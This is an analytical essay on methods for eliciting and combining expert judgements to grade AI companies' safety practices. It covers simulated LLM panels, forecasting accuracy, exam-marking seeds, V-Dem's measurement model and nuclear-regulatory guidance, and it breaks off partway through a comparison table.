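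The nine experts worked on one ransomware scenario with ten risk factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance that a particular step succeeds. They estimated each factor for five levels of AI capability, making 50 estimates. IDEA's four-step question requires four numbers per estimate, so each expert had to supply 200 numbers per round, along with their reasons.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that each scenario takes up to a month of part-time work. They gave experts forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises but did not use the results to weight the experts. A reviewer who covered every domain of the Index would make about as many judgements as one scenario requires.

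The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly an effect of the scale, since a probability cannot exceed 100% but a count of attackers has no upper limit. Letter grades also have limits, so a panel whose grades for a company all fall between a D and a B may disagree about its practices more than the grades suggest.

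Confidence varied just as much. Murray and colleagues reasoned that experts far from the group's average should usually give wider ranges, because equally well-informed peers disagree with them. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the expert's distance from the average ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert near 0.08 was almost as confident when far from the average as when close to it.

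This measure is interesting but rough. An expert who knows something the others don't is right to be confident in an estimate far from theirs. The calculation also uses raw differences, so if it pools probabilities with dollar amounts, the units alone would produce some correlation, because both the ranges and the disagreements are larger for dollars. The measure also cannot show statistical calibration, since the whole group might be wrong.

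One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave identical estimates for all five capability levels of one factor, which suggests that they got tired or lost track. Organisers could catch such answers with an automatic check and ask about them before the discussion. The same check would also catch a reviewer who gives a company the same grade in every domain.

The analysts combined the second estimates by fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and mixing the distributions with equal weights, instead of averaging the limits, as is usual in IDEA.

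No rule for combining experts' estimates can fix a weak link between the evidence and the question. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of the work, SaferAI acknowledges that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation, and that some experts thought a benchmark task had little to do with the step they were estimating. Safety graders face a similar gap when they have to infer what a company actually does from a published policy.

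Larger panels can also share a mistake. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that both groups expected those capabilities no earlier than 2030, but that models already had some of them. The 1.5% estimate can't be checked, but the dates could be, and both groups' dates were too late. Repeated surveys give organisers more chances to notice such errors. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, held its ninth wave in May and June 2026.

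### Language models as panellists

Nine experts needed weeks to estimate one scenario, so SaferAI used a language model for the other eight scenarios. It prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. SaferAI also had the model estimate the ransomware scenario, to compare its estimates with the human panel's.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound because the scenario's total risk is the product of its factors. If the model's figures for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were all 70% lower, its total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, of the human total, even if the probabilities matched exactly. In the actual comparison, the human experts'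 estimate of the added risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. An index that averages grades would at least avoid this compounding.

The model also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI than for a less capable one, although, according to the prompt, the more capable AI could do everything the other could. Only one or two answers from the human panel come close to this logical mistake. A second round did not noticeably improve the model's estimates, so SaferAI used only one round. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the resulting figures without further validation.

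*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, first released February 2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Five copies of a model, each with a different expert persona, give estimates and reasons. Another copy acts as mediator and summarises the answers without attributing them. The panellists then revise their answers.

Risk estimates have no known answers to check against, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on published results for AI agents on three computer-security benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true results was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents.

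These figures are impressive, but they are not evidence for Delphi, because the panels in this test answered only once. The accuracy also depended on recognising names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. (A panel that guesses near the average of the visible results will tend to produce a negative correlation, since that average is lower whenever the hidden result is high.) Most of the accuracy came back once the panel knew the agents' names. Recognising a name helps in estimating a benchmark score, but it would be a fault in a grading panel, because the panel could rely on a company's reputation instead of the evidence.

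Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. In SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. But SaferAI's own simulated experts had resembled the more conservative human experts. When human panels differ this much, a model has a good chance of being close to one of them, so agreement with a single panel is weak evidence.

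In the December 2025 scenario, the simulated panels' medians were again close to the human medians on probabilities and less close on counts. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

One disagreement with the human experts came from a misread question. The briefing for the ransomware scenario listed both the share of victims who pay and the average payment among those who do. Four of the five panellists in each model's panel started from the product of the two, but the question was only about the average payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every capability level.

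Simulated panels are attractive because they can be rerun to test a new wording, and nobody could have reconvened nine busy experts for that. But using five personas added little here, since most of the personas on two models from different companies made the same mistake. Lorenz and Fritz noticed it because they had a human panel to compare with, and without one the personas' agreement would have looked like evidence that they were right.

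### Forecasting skill and grading skill

Models have meanwhile become very good at forecasting. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, reports how people and bots compared on questions from May to August that year on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points a year earlier. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on another set of questions.

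This is much stronger evidence than agreement with a human panel, because the answers can be checked against what happened. It makes models credible panellists for questions such as whether a company will publish a promised report by March. It is weaker evidence that they can judge whether a company's governance deserves a C, because no event can settle whether that grade is right.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) comes closest to a grading test. It uses a detailed rubric to rate how demanding test questions are. Three people rated each of 900 items and settled their differences in a Delphi meeting, and the researchers compared the result with GPT-4o's ratings. Average agreement was 0.86 on an index where researchers generally consider anything above 0.7 good.

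So a model can apply a written scale much as a small group of people does. But the five raters co-wrote the paper, and the index compares the spread of ratings with what random ratings would produce, so it can be high when everyone uses the same narrow part of the scale, even if they rank the items differently. Rating a test question is also a more limited task than weighing a company's incident record against its policies.

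### Models as reviewers of AI companies

The best argument for using models as reviewers is that they can easily repeat a grading exercise. The Future of Life Institute could have a model grade all 54 combinations of company and domain many times, then reword the scale or remove one document and see which grades change. If OpenAI's governance grade fell by a full letter whenever a single page was missing, the human reviewers should know that before they discuss the grade.

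However, repetition is not the same as a larger panel. On the ransomware scenario, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 points, but the models still differed by 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the differences between models, not by the final spread.

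If reviewers' errors correlate at ρ, then k reviewers are worth as much as this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of one model's personas correlate at 0.8, seven personas are equivalent to 1.2 independent reviewers, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 1.25. An organiser who averaged the answers of seven personas and seven people equally would therefore give half the total weight to the equivalent of little more than one independent reviewer.

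Using several models helps, but it raises the other objection, that the obvious candidates come from the companies under review. Four of the five models Lorenz and Fritz tested were made by companies in the Index: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai. The fifth, Kimi K2.5, was made by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which is not in the Index.

No model graded its own developer in these studies, so the size and even the direction of any bias are unknown. Even a small bias could change a company's grade. If one of seven reviewers were Claude and it graded Anthropic one full letter grade too high in every domain, Anthropic's score would rise by 0.14, from 2.66 to 2.80, and its C+ would become a B-.

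Organisers could exclude each model from grading its maker, as they would a human reviewer with a conflict of interest. But then different companies would have different panels, and a lenient model would raise every company's grades except its maker's. Organisers could instead measure the bias. Suppose Claude grades Anthropic 0.6 points higher than the other models do, and every other company 0.2 points higher. General leniency accounts for 0.2 points, leaving 0.4 specific to Anthropic. Some of that might come from the other models marking down a competitor, so the comparison should include models whose makers are not in the Index.

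Models' training data may also include the grades from earlier editions. Organisers can withhold those grades from human experts but can't remove them from a trained model. Lorenz and Fritz dealt with this by preferring studies published after the models' training data ended. An index published every six months could do the same only by using older models.

A model can be useful without submitting grades. Before the second round, it could list passages in the grading sheets, with page references, that conflict with a reviewer's written reasons. Reviewers can check a reference in a minute and ignore it if it is wrong, whereas a wrong grade from the model would directly affect the average.

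## Calibrating reviewers when a grade has no true value

Cooke's classical model scores experts by comparing their answers with true values. This works for quantities such as office rents and salmonella counts, which someone eventually measures. No measurement can show whether Google DeepMind deserved a C in the summer of 2026, so organisers have nothing to compare a reviewer's grade with.

Organisers could invent an answer to score reviewers against, for example by asking each reviewer to predict the panel's average grade. But this would reward reviewers for knowing their colleagues' opinions. It makes more sense to split a grade into parts and score reviewers on the parts that have answers.

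### The parts of a grade

On the AI Safety Index's scale for risk assessment, a B requires robust assessments with limited external review, while a C is for partial assessments with little external input. A reviewer choosing between them has to answer questions like these:

| Part of the grade | Example | Can organisers score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | How many outside laboratories tested the model before release? | Yes, if they have the answer |
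| Forecast | Will the company publish the full test results by 1 March? | Yes, after 1 March |
| Judgement of adequacy | Is this enough outside testing for a B? | No, they can only compare reviewers with one another |

Suppose Rowan gives the company a B and Holly gives it a C. If Rowan thinks three laboratories tested the model when only one did, staff can point out the mistake. If both know it was one but disagree about whether one is enough, staff can't settle the matter by checking records. The grades alone don't show which kind of disagreement it is.

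### Questions whose answers the organisers hold

Hanea and Nane rank calibration questions by subject and timing. The best are predictions about the same subject as the questions the organisers care about, and the worst are past facts about a neighbouring subject. Like the real questions, calibration questions should require experts to weigh several uncertainties, not just remember facts.

That rules out much of what is in the Index's grading sheets. Whether Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice, for example, is public, so asking about it would only test a reviewer's memory. But the Future of Life Institute also receives survey answers from companies before reviewers see them. It sent out its survey on 20 April 2026 and gave reviewers the results on 3 June, and in between, staff could have asked reviewers to estimate some of the replies. For instance, the survey asks about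 each outside evaluator's financial ties to the company, so a reviewer could have given a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the share of OpenAI's evaluators that OpenAI reported as having no such ties.

The question has to be about what OpenAI reported, because the Institute can't verify what companies tell it. Only five companies replied, which limits how many questions can be written. Small counts also fit the classical model badly. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower number the expert can give for the 5th percentile is zero, which implies a 5% chance that fewer than zero reefs will be diseased. Asking for the number of outside laboratories would cause the same problem, so questions about percentages or delays in days are better.

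Factual questions can also be used more simply, without probabilities. After reading a domain's sheet, reviewers could answer five questions about it, such as whether the company could veto publication of an outside test. Because the answers are on the sheet, these are not calibration questions, but they would catch misreadings before those affected a grade. Discussion in the repliCATS groups also helped most often by correcting misunderstandings.

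### Forecasts that resolve before the next edition

Reviewers could also make forecasts with one edition, and staff could check them for the next. The Summer 2026 edition suggests some candidates.

| Question | Form of answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How many days after releasing its next flagship model will Google DeepMind publish a safety report on it? | Number of days | Staff must define "flagship" and "release" beforehand |
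| What will Mistral's next model score on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark? | Score | Mistral may not release a model in time |
| Will xAI return the next company survey, having failed to do so for the first time? | Yes or no | The answer says little about safety itself |
| Will DeepSeek publish a safety framework before the next evidence cut-off? | Yes or no | "No" is an easy guess |
| Will Anthropic restore a pledge to pause development whatever its rivals do? | Yes or no | A partial pledge could count either way |

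A set of questions can fail to show who forecasts well if simple guesses also score well on it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that simple rules also performed well, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving trends. The participants' median forecasts did slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending past trends.

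Most AI companies leave most of their policies unchanged over a six-month period, so a reviewer who answered "no" to every question about change might score very well. Organisers should compare reviewers' scores with the score from always answering "no", and choose questions on which informed people disagree.

They would also need many questions. Wintle and colleagues warn that Brier scores are unstable when a person answers fewer than 20 yes-or-no questions. Their study used 25, the minimum that a team of geopolitical forecasting researchers had set.

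Even 20 questions are too few to reliably tell which of two reviewers is more accurate. Suppose one reviewer is right 70% of the time and another 80%, and their errors are independent. On 20 questions, the weaker reviewer would do at least as well as the stronger one about 30% of the time. With around 100 questions, that would fall to about 6%.

Cooke proposed a version of the classical model for yes-or-no and other discrete questions. Hanea and Nane report that researchers have rarely used it and that it needs many more calibration questions than the usual version. They also advise against mixing discrete and continuous questions, so an organiser couldn't reach the required number by combining both kinds from the table.

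The results would arrive too late for the edition in which reviewers made the forecasts, but this matters less when the panel is stable. Six of the seven Summer 2026 reviewers had also served in the winter and could have had a score by summer, though the newcomer would have had none.

### Seeded scripts in exam marking

Calibrating reviewers on facts and forecasts does not calibrate their judgement of whether a safety practice is adequate. Exam boards have much the same problem, because an essay has no true mark either. They choose some scripts, agree on a mark for each and check whether other examiners give the same one.

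*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, describes how four exam boards check examiners' marking. Before marking begins, senior examiners select some answers and give each a "definitive" mark. The marking software then mixes these "seeds" into every examiner's work, where they typically make up about 5% of the answers. Examiners don't know which answers are seeds. If their marks are close enough to the definitive ones, they carry on. Otherwise the board may give them guidance, retrain them or stop them from marking.

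Examiners also practise before marking real answers. *Online standardisation* describes three phases. Examiners first read papers alongside a provisional mark scheme. They then mark practice answers, and can see the definitive marks and the reasons for them. Finally, they mark a set of answers to determine whether they may start on real ones.

Examiners agree closely on seeds when questions are narrow. In physics in 2015, about 95% of 2.2 million seed marks matched the definitive mark exactly, and the rest were split almost evenly between too high and too low. But agreement falls steeply as questions carry more marks. Dickens, in *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*, reports that nearly half of English literature candidates did not get the definitive grade on a given paper. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics: an update* (2018) found that consistency was stable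 between 2013 and 2017. The boards monitored their examiners throughout, so these figures don't show how much worse marking would be without seeds. But they suggest that seeding is better at catching unreliable examiners than at making essay marks agree, and a safety grade is much more like an essay mark than a physics mark.

The definitive mark is itself an opinion. Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, tested how good it is using 10,786 seed scripts from 724 exam papers, measuring for each paper how strongly the marks correlated with the same candidates' results in their other exams. The average correlation was 0.761 for the senior examiner's marks and 0.778 for the average of the junior examiners' marks. The gap was 0.005 in science and mathematics and 0.027 in the group of subjects that includes the humanities. A single junior examiner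 did worse than the senior one and two did very slightly worse, but three or more tended to do better.

Benton concludes that when junior examiners consistently disagree with a definitive mark, the board could replace it with their average. For a safety index too, the average of the reviewers' private grades would be a better reference point than grades set by the Institute's staff, who would be teaching their own standards to a panel that is supposed to be independent of them. However, Benton checked the average against other exam results, and companies have no equivalent of these.

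Benton's analysis also suggests how much disagreement to tolerate. On a one-question exam paper, even two very accurate sets of marks would differ by an average of about 8% of the total. A domain grade resembles such a paper, and 8% of the Index's scale is about 0.36 points, or roughly the step from a C to a C+. Organisers should therefore not treat a one-step difference as an error.

The Index could not copy the blind part of the procedure, which works because an examiner won't notice a seed among hundreds of anonymous scripts. A reviewer grading nine famous companies would certainly notice a tenth that nobody had heard of. Knowing it was a reference case, the reviewer might take more care over it than over a real company.

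### Anchoring vignettes and the V-Dem model

Political scientists use open reference cases of this kind. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg has recruited more than 5,000 experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions. For example, experts rate citizens' freedom from political killings on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "somewhat respected" and 3 means "mostly respected".

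V-Dem tries to get at least five experts for each country and question, but most experts rate only one country. If one country's experts are stricter than another's, its scores will be lower even if the two countries are equally free, and nobody can detect this from the averages. V-Dem therefore asks experts to rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same information, so differences in the ratings reflect the raters. In 2015–16, V-Dem gave 116 vignettes covering 31 questions to 599 experts from 94 countries. It now has vignettes for nearly all its expert questions, and experts who volunteer usually see them for about a fifth of the questions they have answered.

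Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain how the project uses these ratings. They assume that every country has a true level z on a continuous scale, which nobody can observe directly. An expert perceives z with some random error, whose typical size is σ. The expert also has thresholds, τ₁, τ₂ and so on, that mark where one rating ends and the next begins. The chance that the expert gives rating k is then

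Pr(rating = k) = F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

Here F is the cumulative distribution of the error, usually a normal curve, and τₖ₋₁ and τₖ are the lower and upper limits of rating k.

For example, suppose a company's true level of practice is 0.8, and Rowan and Holly both perceive it with a typical error of 0.5. Rowan gives at least a B when the perceived level is above 0.5, and Holly when it is above 1.0. Rowan then has a 73% chance of giving this company at least a B, and Holly has a 34% chance, only because Holly requires more for a B.

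A third reviewer, Larch, has the same threshold as Rowan but a typical error of 2. Larch has a 56% chance of giving this company at least a B. For a much worse company, at −0.5, Rowan's chance of giving at least a B drops to 2%, but Larch's drops only to 31%, so Larch's grades do little to distinguish better companies from worse ones.

The model estimates the true levels, thresholds and errors together from all the ratings. According to V-Dem's *Methodology*, an expert's estimated reliability and use of the scale determine how much that expert's ratings count. V-Dem publishes each result with a range of uncertainty.

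V-Dem writes each vignette to fall close to the boundary between two ratings. It gives the model this intended position only as a rough starting point, which the experts' ratings can override, whereas an exam board's definitive mark is fixed.

Some vignettes still fail because experts disagree about which of two invented countries is freer, so their ratings reveal little about their thresholds. V-Dem replaced about 20% of its worst-performing vignettes in 2018. Agreement can also be uninformative. Rhead and colleagues point out that a seed with perfect agreement may just be a blank answer. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety in the Summer 2026 Index, and agreement on those grades does not show that reviewers would agree on a hard case.

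The evidence that the model improves ratings is decent but mostly indirect. Pemstein and colleagues cite simulations in which plain averages were inaccurate when experts used the scale differently, and others in which their model did about as well as rival methods or better. V-Dem's own researchers ran most of these tests. In real ratings of political killings in the Netherlands, plain averages gave uncertainty ranges for the Nazi occupation that overlapped with those for peacetime, while the model clearly separated the two. But an earlier version of the model pulled countries with few links to others towards the middle, which lowered the Netherlands' score for 2013–14, the only period for which every expert had given the top rating. Its developers had to change the starting assumptions to fix this.

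Vignettes may also show that no correction is needed. *Anchoring the Experts* used them in a 2010 survey of European party politics and found only limited differences between countries in how experts placed parties from left to right. De la Cerda et al. note that such differences are hard to detect without vignettes, since each expert usually rates only one country's parties.

The V-Dem model has no true values to work from, so it estimates an expert's reliability from how well their ratings agree with everyone else's. An expert who is right when all the others are wrong will look unreliable and count for less. This may be acceptable with thousands of experts, but on a panel of seven it could give too little weight to the only reviewer who noticed something the others missed.

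### Reference cases for a safety index

The full model would not work for the Index. V-Dem's scale for political killings has five ratings and so four thresholds. The Index has 13 grades from F to A+, so for each reviewer, staff would have to estimate 12 thresholds and a typical error from only nine companies per domain. It would be more realistic to estimate a single number for how harsh each reviewer is.

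Differences in reviewers' harshness matter most when readers compare scores across domains or editions, because different people gave those scores. Having all reviewers grade the same reference cases would help make their scores comparable, as V-Dem does with vignettes for experts rating different countries.

Suppose Rowan grades six reference cases and averages 0.5 points below the other reviewers. Part of that gap is probably luck. If a reviewer's random error on one case is 0.5 points, the average over six cases has a standard error of 0.2. If reviewers' real differences in harshness have a standard deviation of 0.3, the best estimate of Rowan's harshness is

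0.5 × 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.35

Staff would then add 0.35 to each of Rowan's grades. In a domain with five reviewers, every company's score would rise by 0.07. If Rowan graded three of the six domains, the overall scores would rise by 0.035, enough to turn OpenAI's 2.28 from a C into a C+. Because the correction depends so heavily on two assumed standard deviations, publishing the corrected score next to the original would be wiser than replacing it.

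A reference case for risk assessment might read: "The company tests its flagship model for biological and computer-security risks before each release. It does not test whether the model can copy itself. One outside laboratory has access for two weeks, and the company approves its summary before publication." This case falls between a B and a C. It names no company, so reviewers can't rely on reputation. But a reviewer may be stricter or more lenient with a paragraph than with ten pages of tables, so a correction based on reference cases could be wrong for the real companies.

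Reviewers could grade old evidence as well as the invented cases. V-Dem asks newly recruited experts to rate a few past years, such as 1900, 1925 and 1950, only to learn how they use the scale. When Robert Trager joined the Index's panel in 2026, staff could have asked him to grade a few of the Winter 2025 sheets. Comparing his grades with the returning reviewers' winter grades would have shown whether the change of panel made the Summer grades harsher, although a new reviewer may well remember the published results.

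If every edition used the same invented cases, staff could also see whether the panel's standards had shifted. V-Dem's critics argue that experts who are gloomy about democracy worldwide mark down their own countries. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 of its experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined globally. They asked a random half about the global trend first. On a scale from 0 to 1, this lowered the experts' ratings of their own country's trend by 0.04, which could easily be chance, and their ratings of local restaurants by 0.08, which was statistically significant. General gloom thus seems to affect the experts' judgments of other things but not of their own subject. However, only a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part, and a brief reminder of bad news may not have the same effect as reading it for years.

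Reviewers can have good reason to change their standards. For example, they may expect more testing for a model that can break into computer networks than for one that can't. If the same invented company got a C+ one year and a C- the next, staff would know that the panel had become stricter, and could ask why.

V-Dem publishes every expert's individual ratings but never reveals who the experts are, whereas the Index names its reviewers and hides their grades. The Index could publish the grades with codes in place of names, but with only seven well-known people on the panel, readers might guess who gave which grade.

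### Whether accuracy should earn weight

The objection to giving more weight to the reviewers who score best on facts and forecasts is that knowing what a company did, or will do, is a different skill from judging whether that is enough.

The evidence mostly supports this objection. Hanea and Nane doubt that skill carries over between tasks and want calibration questions to have exactly the same format as the real ones. That is impossible when the real questions ask for letter grades. In the repliCATS studies, quiz scores predicted forecasting accuracy poorly, even though both tasks had right answers.

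The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament comes closest to the judgements that safety reviewers make. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, so picking out the accurate forecasters would not have settled the disagreement about that risk. This doesn't show that accurate forecasters are poor judges of long-term risk, since nobody knows who is right about it.

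Weighting reviewers by an irrelevant skill does some harm even if it favours no particular view. Suppose one of seven reviewers gets 40% of the weight and the other six get 10% each. If all seven are equally good judges, the weighted average is only as precise as an equally weighted average of about 4.5 reviewers instead of seven.

With a small panel, the weights would probably give one reviewer's view extra influence by accident. Suppose the reviewer who is best at predicting publication dates also has the strictest philosophy, believing that companies should prove their models safe before release, and gives a company a D where the other six give it a C+. With equal weights, the company scores 2.11, a C. If that reviewer's forecasting skill earns them 40% of the weight, the company scores 1.78, a C-.

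The results are still useful as feedback to reviewers, which doesn't change how much anyone's opinion counts. A reviewer who misread the evidence can correct the grade that depended on it. A reviewer whose 90% forecasts come true half the time can learn to be less certain. Reviewers who see that their grades for the same invented company ranged from D to B can discuss what each grade should require.

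The repliCATS team used such a procedure to classify participants' written reasons, which have no true category either. Three analysts applied the categories to sample data, met to resolve their differences, and added the decisions to their instructions. After classifying all the data, they met again, waited at least two weeks so that they wouldn't work from memory, and reclassified all of it. In the main analysis they kept only the categories on which their agreement met a preset standard.

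Practice may not reconcile reviewers who have different views of what is good enough, as with the psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers. Pushing reviewers too hard to agree would only hide such differences. If discussion shows that two reviewers require different things for a B for carefully considered reasons, staff should record the disagreement and leave their thresholds alone.

### The workload

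A reviewer who covers all six domains gives 54 grades. Grading each of the 37 indicators separately would require 333. At the repliCATS pace of about 15 minutes per private judgement, 54 grades would take 13.5 hours. Even at five minutes each, 333 grades would take almost 28 hours, and a second round would add to that.

Grading each indicator separately would show where reviewers disagree, but most indicators are collections of facts. Two staff members could score these independently and publish both sets of scores, leaving the reviewers to judge the facts as a whole.

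Applying the classical model in full would add still more work. With the recommended minimum of 15 calibration questions, each reviewer would have to give 45 percentiles, and the resulting weights would be applied to grades that the model was not designed to combine.

The alternative is to divide the domains. If ten reviewers took three domains each, every domain would have five graders, the same number that V-Dem aims for, and every reviewer would give 27 first-round grades. A feasible round might then go as follows:

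1. Staff write two invented cases for each domain, each close to the boundary between two grades. One or two specialists from outside the panel test them.
2. Reviewers privately grade the six cases in their domains, then discuss them on a call. Staff add any agreed clarifications to the grading scale.
3. Reviewers read the evidence and answer five factual questions per domain. Staff send them the page reference for anything they got wrong.
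4. Reviewers privately grade all nine companies in each of their domains and write down their reasons. Nobody discusses a real company until everyone has finished.
5. In each domain, reviewers discuss the three companies with the widest spread of grades. They then grade those companies again in private and name the fact or argument behind any change.
6. Reviewers answer 20 forecasting questions. Staff send them their results before the next edition.
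7. Staff publish the average and spread of the grades from both rounds, along with scores corrected for harshness.

The table shows the estimated time each reviewer would need. The 15 minutes for a private grade and for a discussion come from repliCATS, and the other times are guesses.

| Task | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Grading reference cases | 6 at 10 minutes | 1.0 |
| Discussing the scale | One call | 1.0 |
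| Factual questions | 15 at 2 minutes | 0.5 |
| First-round grades | 27 at 15 minutes | 6.75 |
| Discussing companies | 9 at 15 minutes | 2.25 |
| Second-round grades | 9 at 5 minutes | 0.75 |
| Forecasts | 20 at 6 minutes | 2.0 |
| Total | | 14.25 |

This is about half of the 27 hours that grading and discussing all 54 combinations would take. It also needs three more reviewers than the Institute had in 2026, and some experts will refuse to give up two working days. If the organisers have to cut something, they should cut the forecasts, which take two hours and can't improve the current edition's grades. The factual questions take only half an hour and could correct a grade the same day.

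## What official guidance requires of expert judgement

Regulators often have to act on expert judgements that nobody can check in time, and anyone who dislikes the result can blame the experts. For a judgement to be defensible, though not necessarily correct, outsiders should be able to see what evidence the experts used, why they reached their conclusions and which views they rejected. Ideally, an independent reviewer should also confirm that the experts did the work properly.

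### Nuclear safety

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed expert judgement for NUREG-1150, its study of severe accidents at nuclear power plants. Critics had complained that there were no principles for collecting and using such judgements, so the researchers developed a ten-step process. They chose experts with a range of opinions, trained them to avoid common biases, documented the findings and kept the experts' uncertainty in the results. They combined the experts' distributions with equal weights. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, a paper from laboratories that worked on the study, describes this formal process as one of the study's major contributions.

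In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each studied the seismic hazard in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The Commission and two co-sponsors asked the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee how future studies should use experts. Its *Recommendations for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* (1997) concluded that such differences came from procedure rather than technical matters. The National Academies noted in an appraisal that the committee wrote mainly about eliciting and combining opinions, and much less about calculating hazards.

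The committee's initials, SSHAC, became the name of a process. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), every SSHAC study needs five features:

1. Every participant has a defined role.
2. The experts evaluate all relevant data, models and methods.
3. They combine these into a model that shows both their best estimate and their uncertainty.
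4. They document the work in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce it.
5. An independent panel reviews the study while it is under way and signs a closure letter at the end.

The model should cover the full range of "technically defensible interpretations". Experts must leave out any view they consider indefensible and explain why, rather than include it at a low weight just to look inclusive.

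The Nuclear Regulatory Commission admits that no quantitative test can show whether a study has captured this range. If such a test existed, nobody would need the study. Confidence therefore has to come from the process and the reviewers' endorsement, and a defensible SSHAC study can still be wrong. AI safety grades can't be tested this way either, so confidence in them has to come from the same sources.

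Much of the guidance is about keeping experts' roles separate. Proponent experts argue for a particular model and defend it against questions, resource experts present data impartially, and evaluators listen to both and decide what to use. One person may switch roles but has to tell everyone. On the AI Safety Index's panel, this rule would matter for someone like Sneha Revanur, whose organisation campaigns for AI regulation. She could argue for a view or evaluate the companies impartially, but the other reviewers should know which she is doing.

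Organisers choose evaluators for their technical knowledge and ability to assess rival models fairly, and try not to let one institution dominate. A possible conflict of interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, but organisers should document it. The sponsor pays for the study and sets its requirements, then has little further involvement.

The peer reviewers check that the evaluators considered the full range of views, justified their choices and followed the process, but they don't have to agree with the model. They start early, because a serious problem found at the end could mean repeating almost the whole study.

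The amount of work depends on the level of the study.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | About two | A small team | Five or more per team | 5–10 experts or 4–6 small teams per topic |
| Peer reviewers | About two | Two or more | Four to seven | Four to seven |
| Contact with outside experts | Little or none | Individual conversations | Workshops | Workshops |
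| Combining judgements | The team builds one model | The team builds one model | Each team builds one model | A facilitator combines separate models, often with equal weights |

Cost rises most between Levels 2 and 3. Sponsors choose a level based on how dangerous the facility is, how complex the technical questions are, how worried the public is and how much money they have. Even a Level 4 study doesn't guarantee that the regulator will accept the result. Xing and Morrow (2024) later wrote broader guidance for the Commission, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, which covers technical issues that have sparse data or are too complex to model accurately.

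### Food safety and health care

The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union on food risks, published its guidance on expert elicitation in 2014. The guidance covers Cooke's method, Delphi and the consensus protocol SHELF. It calls for one group to define the question, a second to select the experts and the method, and a third to run the elicitation.

The Authority's version of Delphi runs for a fixed number of rounds rather than until everyone agrees. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols for Healthcare Decision Making* that it has no definition of consensus. Experts give probability distributions, which the analysts combine mathematically after the last round. In one application, three melanoma experts estimated how often the disease spreads in certain ways, and the analysts averaged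 their answers after two rounds.

Soares and colleagues wrote their report for a task force of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics. It compares five protocols, including one that Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) supported for health decisions.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Combining judgements | Recording reasons | Checking the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
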